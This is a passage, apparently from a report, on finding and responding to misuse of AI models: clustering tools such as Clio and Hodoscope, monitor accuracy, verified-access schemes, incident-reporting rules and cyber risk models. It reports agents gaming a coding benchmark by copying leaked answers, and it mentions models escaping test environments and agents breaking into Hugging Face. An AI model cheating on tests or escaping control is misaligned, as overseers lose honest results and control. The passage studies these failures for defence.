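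These cases show that clustering can find abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. They are weaker evidence that it can find new kinds of harm, since spam and reselling were familiar problems. Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 US elections to look for unforeseen risks. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules already banned.

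Clio also helped check the monitors for named harms. Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged each group of conversations with a model's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The classifiers had flagged several harmless groups too often, including job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

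Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It may also miss someone who spreads requests across models from different companies. Finding no suspicious group doesn't prove that none exists.

### Comparing one group with another

Even with a good map, somebody has to decide where to look. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, suggest starting with whatever one group does much more than others. They built their tool, also called Hodoscope, for AI agents, whose work consists of separate actions such as opening a file or running a program.

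A language model first summarises each action and its apparent purpose in two short lines, leaving out details such as file names. Otherwise the map would group actions by project instead of by what the agent was doing. Hodoscope then converts the summaries into embeddings and places them on a flat map, where similar actions lie close together. For every spot on the map, it calculates how much more common such actions are in one group than in the others:

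Δ(p) = f(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σₕ fₕ(p)

Here p is a spot on the map, f(p) is the density of the chosen group's actions there, K is the number of groups, and h runs over the other groups. Suppose the chosen group has a density of 0.08 and the two others have densities of 0.01 and 0.03. The average of the others is 0.02, so the difference is 0.06, and the map shows the spot in red.

Finally, a person reviews actions from the distinctive areas. Hodoscope can suggest an order that favours distinctive actions but also keeps moving to parts of the map the reviewer hasn't seen, so she doesn't have to read many similar actions.

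Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions by agents taking programming tests. It helped them find a previously unreported form of cheating on a benchmark called Commit0. The benchmark's makers had left earlier versions of the software where agents could find them, and some agents copied the answers. After the makers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a monitor, rated the same trick on another benchmark as routine until the researchers gave it a report of the problem.

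The team then measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. With Hodoscope, the averages on three benchmarks were 1, 4 and 3. With a random order, they were 6, 91 and 29, so Hodoscope reduced the reading 6- to 23-fold.

These tests involved agents that exploited benchmarks, and nobody has shown that the same saving applies to people who misuse a model. The cheating was also fairly common, making up 1.1% of the actions on the benchmark with the largest saving. If 10 of a million accounts belonged to swindlers, a reviewer reading in random order would go through about 91,000 accounts on average before finding one. A 23-fold saving would still leave about 4,000 to read, and 10 accounts might not form a visible cluster.

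Hodoscope works best with a comparison group. At the bank's chatbot supplier, analysts could compare this month's accounts with last month's, or users of a new feature with everyone else. If swindlers are equally common in both groups, the comparison will not reveal them. A distinctive cluster may also be innocent, for instance because thousands of students have just received the same assignment.

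### From an odd cluster to a named harm

Once a reviewer decides that a pattern is harmful, she can describe it, collect examples and give both to an ordinary monitor. The next case will then match a known pattern. With Magnet, experts would divide the new fraud into components and add them to the library.

Language models can help name misuse that fits no existing category. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) applies this idea to online posts that promote illegal goods and services. A model read each post and suggested a name for the activity without using a fixed list of categories, and a second step grouped similar names. This found eight categories missing from the existing list, including usury and software piracy. A version tied more closely to that list found only two.

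Adding a new pattern can make a good monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues gave several monitors six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had helped them find. A weak monitor, GPT-4o-mini, improved from an AUC of 0.62 to 0.68. The strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and at a 5% false positive rate the share of cheating it caught dropped from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led it to focus on those tricks and overlook others. A developer should retest the monitor after each addition, including on older kinds of misuse.

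Using a separate monitor for each harm avoids this problem but increases the number of false alarms. Ten monitors that each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of users together flag 1%, or 10,000 people in a million. Putting all the descriptions into one monitor can make it less effective. Srivastav and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did better with ten definitions at once than with none, but worse than when it had to look for only one.

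New labels also go out of date as scammers change their methods, so someone has to keep searching for unfamiliar clusters after the monitor has learnt to detect the latest one.

### Who is likely to get through

The methods depend on different clues, so they favour different attackers.

| Method | Attacker it is most likely to catch | Attacker it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for one conversation | Someone who asks openly for help with a known crime | Someone who divides the job between conversations |
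| Record of components for each account | A patient attacker with one account and a known method | Someone with a new method or several accounts |
| Clustering across accounts | A gang that repeats one method many times | A lone user, or a gang that varies its requests |
| Comparison between groups | Users of a new method that spreads quickly in one group | Someone whose method is rare or equally common everywhere |

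The gang of five is a good target for clustering because its thousands of attempts leave many similar traces. The payments clerk is much harder to find. He uses one account and asks perhaps twenty questions over several months, most of which an honest clerk might ask. Magnet could detect him if its library includes his kind of theft, but clustering would not, because a cluster of one person would attract no attention.

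Careful experts are also harder to detect, because they need less help, know which requests would look strange, and can do the most revealing steps themselves. Spreading the work across models from different companies leaves each company with only part of the evidence.

None of these methods can detect misuse by people who run their own copy of an open-weight model, because the developer never sees their conversations. The bank may still notice unusual payments, but nobody can connect them to a chatbot's records. The developer also doesn't see some business customers' conversations. Anthropic, for example, excluded certain trusted organisations from Clio because their contracts prevented it from keeping their data.

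Adding more detection methods helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If three methods each missed half of all attackers independently, only 12.5% would escape all three. In practice, the misses are not independent, because a careful expert who makes few requests is likely to escape all three methods, while a careless gang may set off all of them.

### The privacy objection

All these methods require a company to process users' conversations, which are nearly all innocent and can include details of illnesses, debts and problems at work. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem as well as a technical one. In the million-account example, reviewers would investigate about 1,000 innocent people to find nine swindlers.

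The objection is stronger when a company searches for unnamed harms, because it can't tell users in advance what the search will treat as suspicious, as it could if it checked only for a published list of forbidden uses. Unusual people are also more likely to stand out. A small religious community or a group of activists might form a distinctive cluster without doing anything wrong. Tamkin and colleagues recognise the related danger that grouped data could reveal sensitive facts about a community even if it identifies no individual.

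Anthropic's main reply is that Clio lets analysts learn from conversations without reading them. Its summaries leave out private details, the system discards groups with too few accounts, and a model removes any group description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. The company also consulted civil liberties experts and published its method, arguing that openness is better than using such a system in secret.

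These protections apply fully only when Anthropic studies general patterns of use. When it looks for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A rule that hides small groups would also hide a scammer working alone. For these searches, Anthropic protects users by limiting access to a small number of authorised staff and having people review suspicious groups before it acts against an account. The review reduces the risk of an unjust ban, but someone may read an innocent person's conversations in the process.

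Some designs need less information. Magnet could keep a row of ones and zeros for each account instead of years of conversations. The row would still reveal something about the user. A reviewer checking whether the web developer was a swindler would also need the conversations it was based on.

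## Matching the response to the attacker

Once a monitor has flagged an account and a reviewer agrees that something is wrong, the provider has to decide how to respond. A ban, the obvious choice, would probably stop a lone swindler's fraud, at least for a while. But the gang of five would soon have a new account, and a state's intelligence service might learn from the ban which of its habits had exposed it.

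### Seven responses and their costs

| Response | Attackers it can stop | Attackers it only delays | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | People who ask once and give up | Anyone who rewords the request, splits up the job or finds a jailbreak | Blocked work, such as a teacher's sample scam letters |
| Limit or suspend the account | A lone user with one account and little patience | Groups with spare accounts | Lost work and income when the suspicion is wrong |
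| Check identity | People unwilling to attach their names to a crime | Groups that buy or steal identities | Time, loss of privacy, exclusion of people without papers |
| Patch the safeguards | People who can only copy a published jailbreak | People who can find a new one | More refusals of harmless requests that look similar |
| Restrict the ability to verified users | Most people with no professional reason to want it | Groups that can set up a front company or break into a verified one | Paperwork, waiting, and no access for people who can't prove what they do |
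| Warn other companies | Someone who would simply move to the next chatbot | Groups that change their accounts and methods | One company's mistake can follow an innocent person to the others |
| Refer the case to the authorities | People whom the police can identify and reach | Groups abroad, especially those a government protects | A possible investigation of someone who did nothing wrong |

The table doesn't show that an identity check would neither stop nor delay the payments clerk, because he has real papers and a respectable job. The check might still deter him, because he'd know that the company could identify him afterwards.

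Refusing usually takes the least effort, since the company doesn't have to form an opinion about the person. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some requests in real time, including requests to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. But an attacker who is refused learns immediately that he should try different wording.

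Patching works against attackers the company hasn't noticed, because it changes the system for everyone. The other responses act on individual accounts, so the company has to find the right account first.

### Why early responses should be reversible

In the example of the chatbot with a million users, a monitor flagged 9 swindlers and about 1,000 innocent people. Banning them all would be unreasonable, but waiting until a reviewer had read every case would let the swindlers carry on in the meantime.

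A simple comparison shows why a temporary measure makes sense here. Let q be the chance that a flagged user is a swindler, H the loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting against an innocent person. Acting does more good than harm on average when qH is greater than (1 − q)C, which means when

q > C / (H + C)

Suppose a swindler would take $2,000 from his victims, a wrongful ban costs an innocent user $500, and a one-day hold costs $5. If q is the probability that a user is a swindler, a ban is worthwhile when q is above 20%, and a hold is worthwhile when q is above 0.25%, provided the company finishes its review within the day. Among the flagged users, q is about 0.9%, which justifies a hold but not a ban. The second check left about 8 swindlers and 10 innocent people, which raises q to 44% and justifies a ban.

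When the possible harm is huge, the formula supports bans on very weak suspicion. If H is $10 million, it supports banning a user who has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attacker, so nearly everyone the company bans would be innocent. A company that cares about fairness needs a separate limit on how many innocent people it is willing to ban, and it should rely more on holds as the stakes rise. A hold can also do serious harm, for example if a hospital's security team loses its AI model for a day in the middle of an attack.

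A reversible response is only useful if the company keeps the information it needs to reach a better decision. Before it changes anything, it should save the conversations, the account and payment details, and a record of which versions of the model and safeguards were running. These records can help investigators find linked accounts, engineers repair the safeguard that failed, and innocent users win appeals. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that covers severe risks, warns that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. Signatories therefore agree to collect it beforehand and to keep their incident records for at least five years.

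A company can limit the loss of privacy by saving only the flagged accounts and deleting the conversations of people it clears, unless the law requires it to keep them.

### A response for each attacker

No published trial seems to have tested which response works best against which attacker. The pairings below are based on what each attacker can tolerate losing and can replace.

| Attacker | First response | After review | Attacker's likely next move |
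|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Refuse the request and limit the account | Suspend the account, with an identity check before it reopens. Ban it if the evidence of fraud is good. | Gives up or tries another chatbot |
| Capable criminal group | Save the records, look for linked accounts and limit them together | Ban all linked accounts at once, patch the weakness, warn other companies and inform the police | Buys new accounts or switches to an open-weight model |
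| State-backed team | Save the records, block the harmful work, and tell only the few people who need to know | Warn the victims, work with government security agencies, and ban every known account at once | Returns under new identities, or uses its own models |
| Level unclear | Save the records, refuse the risky requests and leave the rest of the account open | Have a person review it by a fixed deadline. Choose by the worst harm the conduct could lead to, and lift the limits if the explanation holds up. | Depends on who it is |

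Most cases will probably fall in the last row. A company sees only requests, so it has to judge by what the person is trying to do and whether an attack is already under way. The clerk's twenty careful questions could also have come from an opportunist or an honest employee. Mistaking him for either does little damage at first if the company starts by treating everyone the same way, by saving the records and refusing dangerous requests.

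The timing of bans matters more against a group. Suppose the gang has 20 accounts and needs 10 hours to replace each one. If the company bans one account at a time, the gang loses 5% of its capacity for 10 hours with each ban and learns something about what triggers one. If the company bans all 20 together, the gang's five members need 200 hours of work, or 40 hours each, to return to full capacity.

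Investigators who wait to find all 20 accounts leave some of them active, and customers may lose money in the meantime. The same problem arises with a state-backed team, which investigators may want to watch a little longer to learn its methods. Blocking the harmful answers while leaving the accounts open is a reasonable compromise, although a careful attacker will notice that the answers have got worse.

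### Verified access for defenders

Good users are especially hard to tell from bad ones in security work. Someone may have to write a program that exploits a flaw in a bank's software to confirm that the flaw is real, and a thief would write the same program. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by checking users and relaxing some safeguards for those who pass.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program went from one level of access to three and began to cover the company's Mythos models. OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, has two levels.

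| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether flaws are real | Proof of identity or of the business, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users by default | Authorised break-in tests and building tools for them | Evidence of past security work, background checks, stricter account security |
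| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users by default | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | The same security plus managed devices, and a review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | For individuals, a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key |
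| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and research into flaws, including with models built for the purpose | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Verified users still face safeguards. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level, and it normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards in place until an approved user or administrator turns on the relaxed ones. On its Astra models, Blue users keep the standard safeguards, and only Red organisations get fewer refusals.

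These checks would keep out the lone swindler. The gang could register a security firm, but Anthropic requires a small testing firm without recognised credentials to have been registered for at least a year, and to have two certified testers and a document from a recent job. A patient group could meet those requirements, and a state-backed team might find it easier to break into a firm that has already qualified. The risk of such a break-in explains why both companies care so much about how users sign in. OpenAI required its existing individual users to have a physical key by 1 October 2026. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in even at its lowest level.

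An insider is a harder case. Anthropic's larger customers can give Defense Access to chosen employees, but on its Team plan, every user gets it. If a small bank on that plan qualified, the clerk in the payments department would have access along with the security staff.

The scheme burdens honest users mainly by delaying or excluding them. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for the highest level. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's offensive level, however good they are, and some approved users will still have requests refused.

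OpenAI also lets approved security firms use its restricted models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access to them. Anthropic allows a similar service if the firm's own staff review the results before the customer gets them. These arrangements extend the models' benefits to organisations that would never pass the checks themselves, but they also make each security firm a more attractive target.

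### Warning other companies

A gang that loses its accounts with one company will probably try another. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in safeguards, threats, and worrying new model abilities. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic also shares technical clues, details of attackers' methods, and its investigators' findings with partners in industry and government.

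Sharing attackers' methods is safer than sharing suspects' names. If one company tells the others that a gang starts its attacks with a particular jailbreak, each can search its own records and judge what it finds. With a shared list of suspects, an innocent person could lose access to several services at once and never learn why.

The arrangement is voluntary, and there seem to be no public figures on how much members have shared or how quickly. It also doesn't cover developers outside the Forum, including the makers of many open-weight models.

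### Reporting deadlines in California and the EU

Reports to governments have fixed deadlines. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026. The EU Code dates from 10 July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The AI Act's own obligations also bind developers that don't sign the Code.

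The SB 53 deadlines below follow the text of the law that CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
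| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

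The EU reporting periods start on the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start them. The first report can be incomplete. The company updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

These periods can begin long after an attack. Suppose the gang breaks into the bank on 1 March, the bank notices two weeks later, and investigators tell the AI company on 20 April that the gang used its model. A report on 25 April would meet the five-day deadline but come 55 days after the break-in. Legally required reports help regulators understand what happened, but they are too slow to protect the gang's next victim.

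California's law covers fewer cases of misuse than the EU Code does. Under the California law, misuse counts as a critical safety incident mainly when it causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The automated espionage campaign by GTG-1002 would probably fall below that threshold, but under the Code it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. Other companies may learn little from California's reports, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and requires only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027.

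Reporting deadlines don't guarantee that regulators have complete information. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, but future incidents may not be. On 6 November 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. These incidents were failures of control rather than misuse, but a company that loses track of its own agents may well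 lose track of its customers' agents too.

### What remains when anyone can download the model

A developer loses most of the seven responses once a model's parameters are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this change from a developer's point of view. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. A developer that can't see how people use its model can't trace a crime back to a user. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

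The developer can still warn people about what the model can do, companies that host models or rent out computing power can close a criminal's account, and the police can arrest him. None of this affects an undetected gang that runs the model on its own machines.

Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and modify that the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The gang would therefore benefit before the clerk did. The gang's advantage shrinks when somebody offers a modified model through a simple website, or when a smaller model becomes as capable.

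Openness also helps defenders. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers to search its own code for flaws, without sending that code to another company or applying for verified access. Whether that outweighs the help to attackers depends partly on how quickly the bank can fix the flaws it finds.

### How much time defenders get

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Defenders don't get all of that time, because they have to wait for access to the new ability too:

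time left = lag − wait for access

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a useful case. On 7 April, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks. If the estimated lags apply, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between 7 August and 7 November. Some defenders had access from the start through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic had announced wider access by 25 August, the date of ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that companies on its Enterprise plan could now have Mythos 5 scan their code, but that verified users had to wait until October.

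| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model | Time left with a four-month lag | Time left with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing participants | 7 April | 122 days | 214 days |
| Enterprise customers, for scans | 25 August | None (18 days late) | 74 days |
| Verified users | 6 October | None (60 days late) | 32 days |

The dates are reliable only if the average lag applies to this model. Open-weight developers may tune their models to do well on tests, in which case the real gap is longer than the measured one. If someone stole a closed model's parameters, the gap would disappear. Customers also had weaker models to use while they waited. Still, the ordinary defenders who had to queue for access have the least time.

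Flaws also take time to fix after they are found. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish the details, and customers then have to install the fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once a patch was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting. About 8% remained unfixed after a year.

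So if a Glasswing participant found a flaw on the first day and the maker needed the full 90 days, the shorter lag would leave customers 32 days to install the patch. At Verizon's pace, fewer than half would manage it. The longer lag would leave them 124 days, enough for most but not all.

### Using the time to strengthen defences

If a dangerous ability becomes freely available within months, safeguards on closed models only postpone the danger. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues for using it to build defences across society. For example, a bank with better defences is safer whichever model a swindler uses, and it can build them without knowing who the swindler will be.

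The most obvious objection is that the interval is too short. Four months may be enough to patch a web browser, but some factories and hospitals run equipment that nobody can update without shutting it down. New frontier models also keep arriving, and if each one exposes weaknesses that take six months to repair but the next comes four months later, defenders fall further behind with every release.

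Money is another difficulty. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, the freely shared code on which much commercial software depends. Spread over 10,000 projects, that would be $3,500 worth of model use each, and the credits would not pay the people who have to check the fixes. The companies that create the risk decide when to release their models, while banks, hospitals and taxpayers pay for most of the protection. A developer could use the promise of stronger defences as an excuse to release a model too early.

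Biosecurity experts worry most about the objection that some harms have no quick remedy. Engineers can copy a software fix to millions of machines almost for free, but a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and administered. For such harms, slowing the spread of the ability to cause them may be worth far more than four months of preparation.

These objections are reasons not to rely on defences alone. They are much weaker reasons to leave the time unused, since the open-weight model will be released anyway unless its developer decides to hold it back. Tse and colleagues draw the related conclusion that developers planning an open release should act on lower levels of ability, because they can't count on catching misuse afterwards.

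### Defences that need no description of the attacker

A software patch works against everyone who would have used the flaw, from a clerk to a foreign state. Defenders have to know about the flaw, but not who would exploit it or why. AI models have made finding flaws much faster, so the shortage is now likely to be of people who can check reports, write fixes and install them. A project that receives 500 valid reports and can fix 10 a week will have fixed about 170 after four months.

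Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI can speed up that comparison too, which makes installing patches slowly more dangerous than it used to be.

Backups need even less foresight, because they don't depend on knowing how the attacker got in. If the bank copies its records every night, an attack that wipes its systems destroys at most one day of records. The copies have to be out of the intruder's reach, and some have to date from before the break-in. Intruders often go unnoticed for two weeks or more, so a bank that keeps only a week of copies might restore the intruder's hidden tools along with its data.

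Restoring from backups also takes time. A bank that can rebuild 100 computers a day needs a month to rebuild 3,000, which is long enough for customers to notice. Even perfect backups don't reduce the leverage of a gang that has stolen customers' records and threatens to publish them.

Public health has a counterpart in untargeted genetic sequencing of wastewater. An ordinary wastewater test looks for the genes of a virus chosen in advance. Untargeted sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage, so it can in principle detect a virus that nobody has described, for example when unfamiliar sequences become more common from week to week.

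A virus is hard to detect in sewage because almost all the genetic material there comes from other sources, mostly bacteria. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with local infection figures to estimate how rare a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 would be. If 1% of people caught the virus in a week, it would account for about 4 in 10 billion to 2 in 10 million of the genetic fragments read, depending on the study.

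That range greatly affects the cost. Suppose analysts need 100 fragments of a virus to be confident, and reading a billion fragments costs $1,000 (both figures are invented). For each sample, they would have to read about 420 million fragments at the favourable end of the range, for roughly $420, and 260 billion at the other end, for about $260,000. Local sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap, so a city can't know its costs until it has tried.

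A cheaper version uses chemical probes that pick out the viruses on a chosen list. In two of the studies, Grimm and colleagues estimated that this would cut yearly costs 24- to 29-fold. But it may also make the test worse at finding viruses that aren't on the list, including unforeseen threats.

Even good sequencing gives a late warning. In a city of a million, new infections in 1% of people a week means 10,000 new infections weekly. If infections double every three days, a method ten times as sensitive would detect the outbreak about ten days sooner. The extra time helps only if the city has a way to respond, such as masks, tests and a plan for using them. Sequencing would also miss a poison or a chemical weapon, because neither has genes.

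## Choosing defences when no threat model can be trusted

Backups, wastewater sequencing, better filters and more investigators work against different attackers, but they are paid for from the same budget. Whoever divides that budget usually doesn't know which attackers will come. One approach is to estimate each threat's likelihood and damage, then choose the defence with the lowest expected loss. The alternative is to do without most of those probabilities and look for defences that work acceptably against many threats, including some that nobody has described.

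### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, has made one of the most detailed attempts to estimate the probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state that steals aircraft designs. Each model multiplies four quantities:

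yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This is close to the risk formula in the safety case, but it leaves out safeguards. The team assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI.

The nine scenarios come from a set of 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, described by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near duplicates, and kept only those where it expected AI to help.

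It then estimated a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the team started with about 700 criminal outfits that use rented ransomware. It estimated that 200 of these are groups of around ten people, that 80 of the 200 attack firms of the right size, that 32 of the 80 both lock and steal data, and that about 10 of the 32 get in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, each with a 50 to 90% chance of success, which multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so

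10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team sent one of its expert reviewers twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified to check that he was reading critically. He objected to all three.

To add AI, the team had to link test scores to crime. It used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. It asked nine security experts questions such as how likely a gang is to get into the firm's network if a given task is the hardest that the gang's AI model can reliably do. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities for each of five increasingly difficult tasks, giving a range with each of the 50 estimates, and then revise the estimates after discussing them with the others.

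This took so much work that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The estimates are linked by a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each probability depends on those that lead into it. A higher benchmark score therefore changes the chance of breaking in, and later steps matter only if the earlier ones succeed. (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes the same technique for setting thresholds.) A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and calculates the year's harm. Repeating this 100,000 times gives a spread of results. The language model's estimates for ransomware against smaller firms were as follows.

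| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The most likely value is almost the same as the baseline, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the team calculated the baseline by simple multiplication. The human experts expected AI to increase harm far more than the language model did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The estimate can therefore depend more on who makes it than on how good the AI is.

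In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected harm. It lowered the expected harm from state espionage and from ransomware against large firms, which is hard to believe. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. One is the language model's reasoning that AI tools would sometimes get in the attackers' way. The other is a fault in the method, because the model's ranges tended to be narrower than the baseline's and so cut off the rare large losses that raise an average.

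The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. It finds comparisons more useful, such as which steps of an attack become easier with AI, because extra defences might help most at those steps. The models can't yet be used to compare defences, because they don't include safeguards or how defenders would react.

In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic argued that it would be better to ask experts directly about the outcome than to build a model from benchmark scores. SaferAI's researchers conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and said they were adding other evidence, such as incident records. Unlike a direct answer, though, a detailed model lets two experts who disagree about the total find the step where their estimates differ.

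### A scenario outside the nine

An attack outside the nine scenarios adds nothing to SaferAI's total, as with the sum over NIST's threat profiles. The models can also miss unknown routes to a harm they include. Bayesian networks often have a "leak" term, a small probability that something outside the diagram causes the outcome, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the known route succeeds 6.4% of the time and the leak is 1%, the total probability of the outcome is 7.3%. Someone still has to choose the leak value, and estimates of missing threats from the overlap between two teams' lists could help, though they would often be too low.

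The risk from a new kind of attack is hard to estimate even when somebody has thought of the attack. Suppose no amateur has ever attacked the system that banks use to pay each other. The baseline then has zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The experts would have to guess the number of attackers directly. The team accepts that it would need a different kind of risk model for entirely new threats.

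The methodology paper defends its preference for familiar attacks by arguing that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. One of its examples of a novel attack was an AI agent acting as the attacker. The paper came out in December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. That incident wasn't misuse, and a single case can't show that novel attacks cause much of the total damage, but a new kind of attacker evidently did appear within twelve months.

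A scenario missing from the list can also do far more damage than one on it. None of the nine scenarios involves a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, surveyed experts on what would happen if AI that could help build destructive worms became widely available. In that case, their median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose to tens of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against smaller firms. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most, so a company wouldn't have known which policy to choose even if the experts had agreed on the probability.

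### Planning for an enemy nobody can name

Nuclear regulators can't wait for good statistics on terrorist attacks, so they use a design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) defines this as a description of the attackers, both insiders and outsiders, against whom a site must design and test its protection. The US version, in section 73.1 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, covers vehicle bombs, cyberattacks, and well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and may have help from an insider. The commission keeps the finer details secret.

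A plant must be able to withstand this attack, however unlikely it is. Defeating a foreign army is the government's job, but operators need plans for keeping the reactor cool after an explosion or fire destroys a large part of the site. Those plans work the same way whoever caused the damage.

The regulator's decision about which threats nuclear plants must defend against depends partly on money. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office criticised how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had consulted the industry on a draft description of the threat. The consultation made it appear that the commission had changed the draft to suit what plants could feasibly defend against, rather than what terrorists might do.

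An AI company could similarly name the gang of five as the attacker its safeguards must withstand. The novice in the safety case, who has less than $30,000, already serves much the same purpose. The company would then need separate plans for defending against a state-backed team, and an agreement with the bank and the government about who carries them out.

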